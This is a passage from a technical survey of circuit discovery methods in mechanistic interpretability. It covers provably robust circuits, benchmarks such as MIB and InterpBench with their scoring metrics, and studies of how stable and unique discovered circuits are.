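The 100% figures follow from the method, which accepts a removal only if it is proved. The more informative results are that the proved circuits are only slightly larger, and that most of the sampled circuits fail very close to inputs on which they worked. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or means passed the test for patching robustness. The guarantee covers only small changes around particular images, not new images.

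The proofs can also support claims about minimality. Adding a component to a circuit can lower its ordinary faithfulness, since the component may push the output away from the answer. Hadad and colleagues show that this can't happen if three conditions hold: the circuit has both kinds of robustness, the range of replacement values covers the range of inputs, and values from different inputs can be combined freely within that range. A search that tests components one at a time then ends with a subset-minimal circuit.

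Under the same conditions, blocking sets give a lower bound on the size of the smallest possible circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the full model's behaviour. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. For $\min(a,b)$, both $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ are blocking sets, so a circuit needs both units. For $\max(a,b)$, the only blocking set is $\{a,b\}$, so one unit is enough. In some experiments, the search found circuits that matched the lower bound and were therefore as small as possible.

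Scale is the main obstacle. The proved circuits contained about 5 to 66 neurons or filters, in networks from standard verification benchmarks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such techniques still work only on small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved similar properties for a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, trained to close quotation marks and brackets. To reach the size of GPT-2 small, Somani had to change the model, including removing its normalisation layers and replacing the relevant attention heads with short symbolic programs. A three-edge circuit then provably chose the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, even when every number in the final residual stream shifted by up to 0.01.

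The proof applies only to the rebuilt model. Without the symbolic programs, small circuits for the bracket task made rare errors on new prompts. The only circuit that was exact on all the new prompts kept all 144 attention heads.

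## Benchmarks for circuit discovery

A good score for one circuit is weak evidence about the method that found it. To compare methods, researchers run them on the same tasks and measure either how well each method recovers a known circuit or how faithful its circuits are across a range of sizes.

### Scoring against a known circuit

Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as a classification problem, in which a method classifies each edge as inside or outside a reference circuit. For a given cut-off score, the true positive rate is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random edge from the reference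 circuit outranks a random edge outside it.

Suppose a method ranks five edges, and only the edges ranked first and third belong to the reference circuit. There are six ways to pair an edge inside the circuit with one outside it, and the inside edge ranks higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A random ranking would average 0.5.

AUROC can overstate a method's accuracy when the circuit is small. If a network has 32,000 edges and the 1,000 circuit edges all rank just below 3,100 irrelevant ones, the AUROC is 0.9, even though none of the top 3,100 edges belongs to the circuit.

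ACDC returns a set of edges instead of a ranking, so researchers have to repeat the search with different thresholds to draw its curve. Bian and colleagues compared methods this way at the level of nodes. Their noise-based mask, IBCircuit, recovered the manual IOI circuit better than ACDC did, but ACDC did better on Greater-Than.

Such comparisons are only as reliable as the reference circuit, and hand-found circuits have known gaps. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the published circuit for Python docstring completion on new prompts, replacing all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. The circuit gave the model's answer only 34% of the time. Learned edge masks of the same size averaged 37%. An overlap score would count every edge where those masks differ from the manual circuit as a mistake.

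A discovered circuit can also match the model better than a manual circuit in one respect and worse in another. On the same task with mean ablation, one EAP-IG circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested reproduced more of the model's errors than the manual circuit did (69.4% versus 35.8%) but fewer of its correct answers (65.6% versus 77.1%).

A method's score also depends on whether the benchmark counts nodes or edges. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its edges.

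### Networks with built-in circuits

Researchers can avoid these doubts by building a network whose circuit they know in advance. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of each component follows from the program. However, compiled weights are very different from trained ones, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on an ordinary language model.

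InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of small transformers trained by gradient descent to contain a specified circuit. The training procedure swaps activations between inputs and penalises the network if its output differs from what the same swap would produce in the intended program. It also penalises the network if components outside the circuit affect the output.

InterpBench lists the nodes of each model's built-in circuit, while most search methods return edges, so the circuit must be converted before the two can be compared. Geng and colleagues found that copying only the listed edges could leave out contributions that the nodes normally make, so they kept every outgoing edge of each node. The resulting reference circuits matched their models' answers on 97.3% to 100% of test prompts across ten tasks. EAP-IG circuits of the same size did at least as well on every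 task, averaging 99.7% to 100%. A circuit found by search can therefore reproduce the model better than the intended one when everything else is ablated.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most language models have no known circuit, so *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) evaluates circuits by faithfulness rather than by comparison with a known circuit. The benchmark covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It also has a separate track for locating individual variables inside a model's activations, which doesn't involve circuits.

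| Task | What the model has to do | Models | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person mentioned once | All four | 10,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama | 34,400 and 17,400 |
| Multiple choice | Pick the letter for an object's colour, which the prompt states | Qwen, Gemma, Llama | 110 |
| ARC (easy) | Pick the answer to a school science question | Gemma, Llama | 2,251 |
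| ARC (challenge) | Answer harder questions of the same kind | Llama | 1,119 |

This gives twelve combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately. Researchers can develop methods on a public test set, but the leaderboard uses a private one, which for IOI contains new names and objects.

Each prompt has fixed corrupted versions, or counterfactuals, so every method uses the same comparisons. In the multiple-choice tasks, for example, a counterfactual can change the answer letters or the order of the answers. The metric is the logit difference between the correct answer to the original prompt and the correct answer to the counterfactual. Some counterfactuals in the dataset keep the correct answer, so the difference would always be zero and they can't be used with this metric.

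A method has to supply circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges, and the full model completes the curve. A whole node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node counts as a fraction of them. The benchmark plots normalised faithfulness $f$ against the share of edges $k$ and computes two areas:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

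The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do better on the task, even if they outperform the model. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the model, so lower is better.

Here are two made-up methods, tested at only four sizes.

| Share of edges | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
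| Method B | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The CPR of method A is the sum of three trapezoids:

$$0.1\cdot\tfrac{0+0.8}{2}+0.4\cdot\tfrac{0.8+1.4}{2}+0.5\cdot\tfrac{1.4+1}{2}=0.04+0.44+0.60=1.08.$$

Method A's CMD uses the distances from 1, which are 1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and comes to $0.06+0.12+0.10=0.28$. Method A does better on CPR and worse on CMD because its half-size circuit scores higher than the full model.

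Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits, which is odd because researchers are looking for small ones. On the benchmark's grid, raising faithfulness from 0 to 1 at all four circuit sizes up to 1% adds only 0.014 to CPR.

### Results by method and ablation type

The table gives CMD for selected methods and tasks. The last column gives the AUROC on a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench's approach.

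| Method and replacement value | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | ARC (challenge), Llama | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching, counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
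| EAP, optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – | – | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG over embeddings, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG over activations, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of nodes, counterfactual | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Learned edge mask, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | 0.74 |

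EAP-IG over embeddings did best on average across both area scores. Exact patching measures the effects that EAP estimates, but although it did best on IOI in GPT-2, it did poorly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and note that it also tests each edge separately. Node circuits did badly partly because each node takes up so much of the permitted circuit size.

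EAP scores higher with counterfactual values than with means or optimal constants. The evaluation also uses counterfactual values, so it matches the search. On the network with a known circuit, EAP scores slightly higher with means than with counterfactual values. These scores come from a single network, though, and the random ranking's score of 0.44 suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little.

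A method's CPR and CMD don't always come from the same series of circuits. For any one series, CMD is at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP-IG over embeddings has a CPR of 1.85, so its CMD would be at least 0.85 if both scores came from the same series, but it is 0.03. A likely explanation is that ranking edges by signed scores favours CPR, while ranking them by absolute scores favours CMD.

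### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition based on the benchmark in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The table compares the best entry from each team with two baselines on IOI, using figures from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Method | GPT-2: CPR | GPT-2: CMD | Qwen: CPR | Qwen: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG over embeddings | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
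| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Stable edges with integer programming | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Path effects with counterfactuals | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Mondorf and colleagues built the hybrid ensemble by averaging the scores from three versions of EAP and an edge mask initialized from EAP-IG scores and then trained. Nikankin and colleagues improved the selection step. They discarded edges whose EAP-IG scores changed sign across resamples of the data, reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and used integer programming to assemble the circuit. Their method had strong CMD scores on most tasks, but on multiple choice in Llama it scored 0.45, which is worse than plain EAP's 0.09 because lower CMD is better.

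Brunello and colleagues scored paths from the input to the output and gave each edge the sum of the scores of the paths through it. This worked well in GPT-2 but not in Qwen, which has more layers and therefore many more paths. They suspect that their search covered too few of Qwen's paths.

On IOI, existing methods were already within 0.03 of a perfect CMD score, so the competition had little room for progress on that metric. Most of the improvement was in CPR, where a score of 2.43 means the circuits' logit differences averaged well over twice the model's.

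### The newest leaderboard entries

Matryoshka Attribution (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the official leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a single ranking of edges by drawing a random circuit size at every training step and rewarding the resulting circuit for a high logit difference.

An average CPR of 5.6 implies that the circuits far overshoot the full model's performance. Their average CMD would be at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for a random ranking. The leading entry is therefore very good at finding edges that favour the correct answer, but its circuits poorly reflect how strongly the model prefers that answer.

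Arora and colleagues recognise the overshoot and the weight on large circuits as flaws of CPR. They add a measure called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On this measure, Matryoshka Attribution beats integrated gradients or scores slightly lower, depending on the component type.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the node circuits found by Matryoshka Attribution and JuntaLearner on the public test set. Across the twelve combinations, the average CMD was about 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but its faithfulness also rose faster in small circuits, so its lead in CPR isn't entirely a product of the metric.

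In another example from the same paper, one curve rises early, while another stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD, but the early curve scores better on a metric with logarithmic weights, 0.76 to 0.59.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, relevance patching had the lowest CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second lowest on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD close to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

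### When a better score means a worse circuit

A leaderboard can guide progress only if better circuits get better scores. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit, they measured faithfulness as KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, and held-out behaviour as the share of answers that match the model's on 100 other prompts. For the Greater-Than task, which has many right answers, they counted any valid year. They say that faithfulness misranks a pair if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has worse held-out behaviour.

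The first experiment tested the score separately from the search, using circuits made without a discovery algorithm. Each was made by replacing between one component and 75% of the components in a reference circuit. The second experiment ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned edge mask 30 times each per task. The table gives the results for four tasks with circuits found by hand. The deficit is the held-out agreement lost by relying on the score, in percentage points.

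| Replacement value for faithfulness | Edited circuits: misranked | Median deficit | Deficit of at least 5 points | Discovered circuits: misranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another prompt | 5.7% | 1 | 12% of misrankings | 18.0% |
| Mean | 15.5% | 3 | 38% of misrankings | 27.6% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 14 | 65% of misrankings | 41.2% |

Misranking rates were similar with logit difference or probability difference instead of KL divergence. Misranking was rarer in InterpBench but still affected 8.7% of pairs of discovered circuits when the replacement values came from other prompts.

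The size of the problem depends on what counts as a mistake. Held-out behaviour is always measured using activations from other prompts, so the last two rows partly measure disagreement between two kinds of ablation. In the first row, the median deficit is one prompt out of 100. Discovered circuits are also often hard to rank because they are nearly equal in quality. The 333 larger failures among edited circuits in the first row are stronger evidence than the overall rates.

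Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to "context distortion". The components in a circuit receive replacement values as inputs, and one circuit may perform better than another on these unusual inputs without being closer to the model's normal computation. To test this, they took 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking on both the validation and held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough.

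This is good evidence that the surrounding activations influence the ranking. But the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so its value as an explanation depends on how rarely the same search would overturn a correct ranking. Held-out behaviour is still a test of outputs, so neither score would distinguish two circuits that produce the same answers in different ways.

### CircuitKIT's separate checks

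CircuitKIT avoids a single score. Seth and colleagues provide six checks, which researchers can run together or separately.

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness when everything outside the circuit moves towards its corrupted value |
| Ablation | Faithfulness with zeros or means outside the circuit |
| Stability | Overlap and rank correlation between circuits from different samples of the data |
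| Robustness | How much the patching score changes under paraphrases, irrelevant sentences or other corruptions |
| Baselines | Performance compared with random circuits and circuits chosen by weight size |
| Generalisation | Faithfulness on a related task divided by faithfulness on the original one |

An optional seventh check repeats the discovery and measures how consistently an intervention based on the circuit has its intended effect. The library does not return a faithfulness score when the clean and corrupted prompts produce nearly the same result, because the score's denominator would be close to zero.

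The separate results show trade-offs, but some need to be read together because a poor circuit can still score well on generalisation or robustness. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.3 on both the original and the related task has a perfect generalisation ratio of 1, and a circuit that performs equally badly on every paraphrase counts as robust.

### Can these benchmarks judge same-class methods?

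The published MIB and shared-task tables include no methods that compare inputs of the same class, so there is no direct evidence of how such methods would score. However, the structure of the test puts them at a disadvantage, as the four-unit network shows. Its score for class 1 is $h_1+h_2$, where $h_1$ responds to the class and $h_2$ is always on. A same-class method may give both units equal importance and happen to rank $h_2$ first. The table gives the CPR with $h_1$ first and with $h_2$ first, counting each unit as a quarter of the network.

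| Replacement value | Faithfulness of $\{h_1\}$ | Faithfulness of $\{h_2\}$ | CPR with $h_1$ first | CPR with $h_2$ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an input of class 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With counterfactual values, including $h_2$ makes the circuit larger without improving it, because the counterfactual gives $h_2$ the same value. With zeros, the two orders are equally good.

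In the closest comparison, Brunello and colleagues ran their path search on IOI in GPT-2 once by removing paths and once by replacing them with counterfactual values. Replacement raised CPR from 0.72 to 2.24 and lowered CMD from 0.28 to 0.02. They explain that removal finds edges relevant to the task, while the benchmark rewards edges relevant to the counterfactual. In Qwen, where the method did badly with both, the choice made almost no difference.

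Information flow routes, which use no counterfactual, show the same pattern. They have a worse CMD than a random ranking on IOI in Llama, but they match EAP-IG over embeddings on the network with a known circuit, where both have an AUROC of 0.71. However, these routes measure contributions to the residual stream instead of effects on the answer, so some of their poor CMD scores are probably accurate.

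MIB fairly tests which components make the model choose one answer over another, but same-class methods often address a different question, such as what the model uses on every prompt of a task. The original evaluation of Spectral Circuit Analysis used patching, so it has the same limitation.

A fairer benchmark could use networks that mix class-specific units, constant but necessary units and irrelevant units, as in the four-unit example. AUROC would then measure separately how well a method finds the class-specific units and the constant but necessary ones. Compiled networks suit this better than networks trained through swaps, because swapping a constant component's activation changes nothing and so can't train the network to use that component.

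For ordinary language models, the test should report results for several replacement values side by side, including one that removes what the prompts share. It should also penalize components that support every task, since ablating the components that process English would damage indirect object identification (IOI) too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' net score, which subtracts the damage to other tasks, is one option, but it would also penalize shared components that a task needs.

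Methods that look for different mechanisms within one class need a different kind of ground truth. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy after one cue and recall a stored answer after another, and these could serve as a model for a benchmark. The benchmark could mix the two kinds of prompt without labels and score how well a method separates them. It would also need networks with only one mechanism but equally varied prompts, to catch methods that report separate mechanisms whenever the wording differs.

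## Whether the discovered circuit is stable and unique

Researchers usually run a circuit search once, on one sample of prompts. A different sample might give a different circuit. The network might also contain several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well, and then no amount of data would single one out.

### Discovery as statistical estimation

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from limited data. Let $S_e(x,x')$ be the effect of patching edge $e$ on clean prompt $x$ with corrupted prompt $x'$. The quantity of interest is the average effect over all prompts that belong to the task, but a researcher has only $n$ of them:

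$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}\big[S_e(x,x')\big],\qquad \hat\mu_e=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}S_e(x_i,x_i').$$

The circuit consists of the edges with the largest estimates, such as the top three in a network of five edges. This cutoff can turn small errors in the estimates into large differences in the circuit.

| Edge | True average | Estimate from sample 1 | Estimate from sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
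| B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Sample 1 gives the circuit {A, B, C} and sample 2 gives {A, C, D}, even though no estimate is off by more than 0.03. The Jaccard similarity of the two circuits is only 0.5. If the effects are additive, the circuits account for 1.92 and 1.89 of a total of 2.51, so they are almost equally faithful.

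If an edge's effect has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05, and errors of this size are normal.

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by patching every edge exactly, prompt by prompt, on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, so scores vary between prompts even without approximation. EAP scores varied more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more prompts reduces the error from both sources, but edges with scores near the cutoff may need a very large sample.

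### How much circuits vary

To see how this affects finished circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, changing the prompts in three ways. They used bootstrap resampling to draw 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times in a dataset and others not at all. They also generated new prompts and paraphrased the existing ones. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between circuits.

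| Task and model | Resampled | New prompts | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did. On IOI in Llama, circuits from resampled prompts also disagreed with the model on 66% of examples, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts. The two experiments therefore probably differ in more than their prompts.

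Some of the circuits are also too small to be informative. On agreement in GPT-2 small, the similarity was a perfect 1, but the circuit had only one edge. Circuits of 3 to 12 edges for IOI in Llama Instruct disagreed with the model on at least 69% of examples. If circuits like these are unstable, that is little evidence of how stable a circuit would be if it reproduced the model's behavior.

The discovered circuit also depended on the search settings. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and replacement value in Llama Instruct. On the Greater-Than task, the lowest similarity to the most central of the seven circuits was 0.09, although six of the seven disagreed with the model about equally often.

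The discovered circuits vary, but within a small part of the model. Varying many settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits, which together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and a handful in more than 80%. The most common edge, found in 91.5% of circuits, ran from a late MLP block to the output, which fits the explanation from manual analysis of how the model favours later years.

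Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average similarity over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The similarity measure counts every edge equally, so a circuit could fall below 0.8 because of unimportant edges near the cutoff for inclusion.

### Better scores and different templates

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that a better scoring rule can remove some of this variation. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. This gives every step equal weight, even if the activation hardly moves in some steps and jumps in others. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

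$$s=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial Y(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big),$$

where $x^0,\ldots,x^K$ are evenly spaced inputs along the path and $a^k$ is the activation at $x^k$.

For example, let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along the path. One activation, $a=t^2$, adds $a^2$ to the metric, and another, $b=t$, adds $0.8b$. Patching $a$ changes the metric by 1, and patching $b$ changes it by 0.8. With many steps, EAP-IG reverses their order by giving $a$ a score of 0.67 and $b$ a score of 0.8, while CEAP gives the correct values.

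Wu and colleagues prove that when the metric is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks components correctly, while EAP-IG can misrank them. A transformer's output is rarely such a simple sum, so they also tested both methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits each method found across the samples. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

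Some differences between circuits come from the prompts themselves, and no scoring rule can remove them. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Circuits for IOI and Greater-Than also depended on the template. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing had a much smaller effect, perhaps because they averaged over whole datasets before selecting edges.

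Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible because a task can have unlimited templates. This goes further than their evidence, which is mostly about how much circuits overlap. Circuits with different edges can work interchangeably, as Makou and colleagues showed with word frequency. Wu and colleagues offer more direct evidence from a single case. They patched one prompt using a circuit found on another, intending to make the model favour plural verbs, but it favoured singular ones.

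They also tested whether models trained with very few nonzero weights use the same circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so each component may simply have had more functions.

A circuit's faithfulness can vary between prompts even when its edges are well chosen. On one agreement prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges but about 80 for a larger one. Wu and colleagues trace such values, like the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found, to prompts where the faithfulness score's denominator is close to zero. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts.

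### Certified Circuits

Another response to unstable edges is to leave them out. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a procedure that can be added to any discovery method:

1. Collect examples of one concept, such as 50 images of crocodiles.
2. Delete each example with probability $p$, and repeat this to create 1,000 smaller datasets. In the image experiments, $p$ is 0.6, so each dataset keeps about 20 images.
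3. Run the discovery method on each dataset.
4. For each component, count the share of runs that include it.
5. Keep the component if a statistical test shows that this share is above a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.95 for images. Rule it out if the share of runs that exclude it is above $\tau$.
6. Abstain on all other components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The procedure comes with a guarantee about changes to the original examples. Suppose someone replaces one image. In a share $p$ of the runs, step 2 deletes that image anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. One change can therefore shift a component's vote by at most $1-p$, and $r$ changes can shift it by at most $1-p^r$. A component whose vote exceeds $\tau$ keeps its majority if $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12$, so the guarantee covers

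$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements. With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, one change can lower a vote from 0.95 to 0.55, and two can lower it to 0.31. The guarantee therefore covers one change.

Anani and colleagues prove only that a certified component keeps its majority, which is weaker than their stated guarantee that the certified circuit stays the same. If a component's vote fell to 0.55, it would still have a majority but would no longer pass the threshold of 0.95, so a new run of the procedure would leave it out.

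For language tasks, the reported guarantees cover up to 59 changes, using 100 prompts and $p=0.99$. With these settings, each run keeps one prompt on average, and 37% of runs keep none. Unless these empty runs are ignored, a component can receive 95% of the votes only if the search also selects it without any data.

The table compares certified circuits with ordinary ones from the same discovery methods, in the image classifier ResNet-101 and in GPT-2 small. It gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes and, in brackets, the share of components kept.

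| Test data | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| Photographs that mislead classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| IOI with distracting clauses | 98% | 99% (80%) | 100% (49%) |
| Harder IOI with distracting clauses | 79% | 85% (30%) | 91% (30%) |
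| Greater-Than with distracting text | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (0.8%) |

The certified circuits are usually much smaller, and they transfer well to new data. However, the image scores use only images of the circuit's own class, so a network that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% for crocodiles. The full model recognises only 7% of the misleading photographs, so a circuit that recognises 94% of them does not reproduce the model's behaviour. It may have lost the components that support competing answers.

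The evidence for stability is stronger than the evidence for uniqueness. Across 40 repetitions with different random deletions, circuits for the same image class had an average overlap of 0.973. Keeping every component that appeared in more than half of the runs gave less accurate circuits than using a stricter threshold, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gains. Repeating the runs adds relatively little time because they can share the scores of individual images. For ResNet-101, 1,000 runs took 2.4 times as long as one.

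### Stable but not unique

Even a stable circuit may be one of several that work. If the output is $\max(a,b)$ and ACDC always tests $a$ first, it deletes $a$ and returns $b$ on every sample. A vote across samples would then select $b$, although $a$ works equally well. Results can also vary when there is only one correct answer. In the five-edge example, the three strongest edges are A, B and C, and a large enough sample would show this, but small samples give varying results. Instability is therefore consistent with non-uniqueness but doesn't prove it.

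Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, removed sampling error by studying networks small enough to check every candidate circuit on every input. They trained these networks on Boolean functions such as exclusive-or. The criteria that researchers normally use failed to single out one explanation at any stage:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's output without error.
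- The neurons of a single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms responded exactly as the network did when the researchers swapped intermediate values between inputs.
- One algorithm matched several different groups of neurons.

A network simple enough to check by hand shows how two interpretations can fit the same neurons. Its hidden neurons are $n_1=x_1+x_2$ and $n_2=\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$, and it outputs 1 if $n_1-2n_2$ is above 0.5.

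| Active inputs | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_1-2n_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One interpretation is that $n_1$ detects at least one active input, $n_2$ detects two, and the network computes "$n_1$ but not $n_2$". But $n_1$ equals 1 only when exactly one input is active, so another interpretation is that $n_1$ already represents the answer and the output copies it. Both interpretations fit all the inputs.

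A swap can distinguish the two interpretations. If $n_1$ takes the value 2 from the case with two active inputs while $n_2$ stays at 0, the network outputs 1. The first interpretation predicts this output, while the second predicts 0. Swaps are therefore a stricter test, but in the trained networks more than one algorithm still achieved a perfect score on them.

Some of these conflicts are less troubling than others. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network may perform the computation in both places.

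### Low-overlap circuits in language models

The networks in that study had only a few neurons. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They used DiscoGP and added their own penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit.

Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits, A and B, have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both choose the correct name every time. The circuits share 96 edges, which is close to chance, as Chen and colleagues note, but still about twice the 46 that two random sets of these sizes would share. On eight other sets of prompts, pairs of circuits with at least 91% accuracy had Jaccard similarities of 0.05 to 0.11.

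Without a penalty, 20 random starts on IOI gave circuits with about 990 edges each, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. With the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone gave the correct name more than 90% of the time, which suggests that a small common core exists, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against one.

They reduced this core to three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from the head to the output. This circuit has an accuracy of 86.7%. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the output scores of the names it attends to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it attends equally to all earlier tokens. It may therefore lower the repeated name's score more than the other name's only because the repeated name occurs twice. If so, the circuit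 solves the task by counting names, whereas the head works differently in the full model.

When Chen and colleagues removed these three edges from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy dropped to 52.3%. When they prohibited the edges during the search, DiscoGP found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the full set of IOI prompts, though searches restricted to a single name order still found good circuits without them. In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. This is hard to explain because the edges form a chain, so removing one should already break it.

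Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active during normal processing. Their removal test raises doubts about this. Removing circuit A from the model lowers accuracy to 46%, although 93% of circuit B's edges remain. Circuit B can perform the task when everything else is set to zero, but its remaining edges don't keep accuracy up when only A is removed. The edges B shares with A may be essential, or the remaining edges outside B may interfere.

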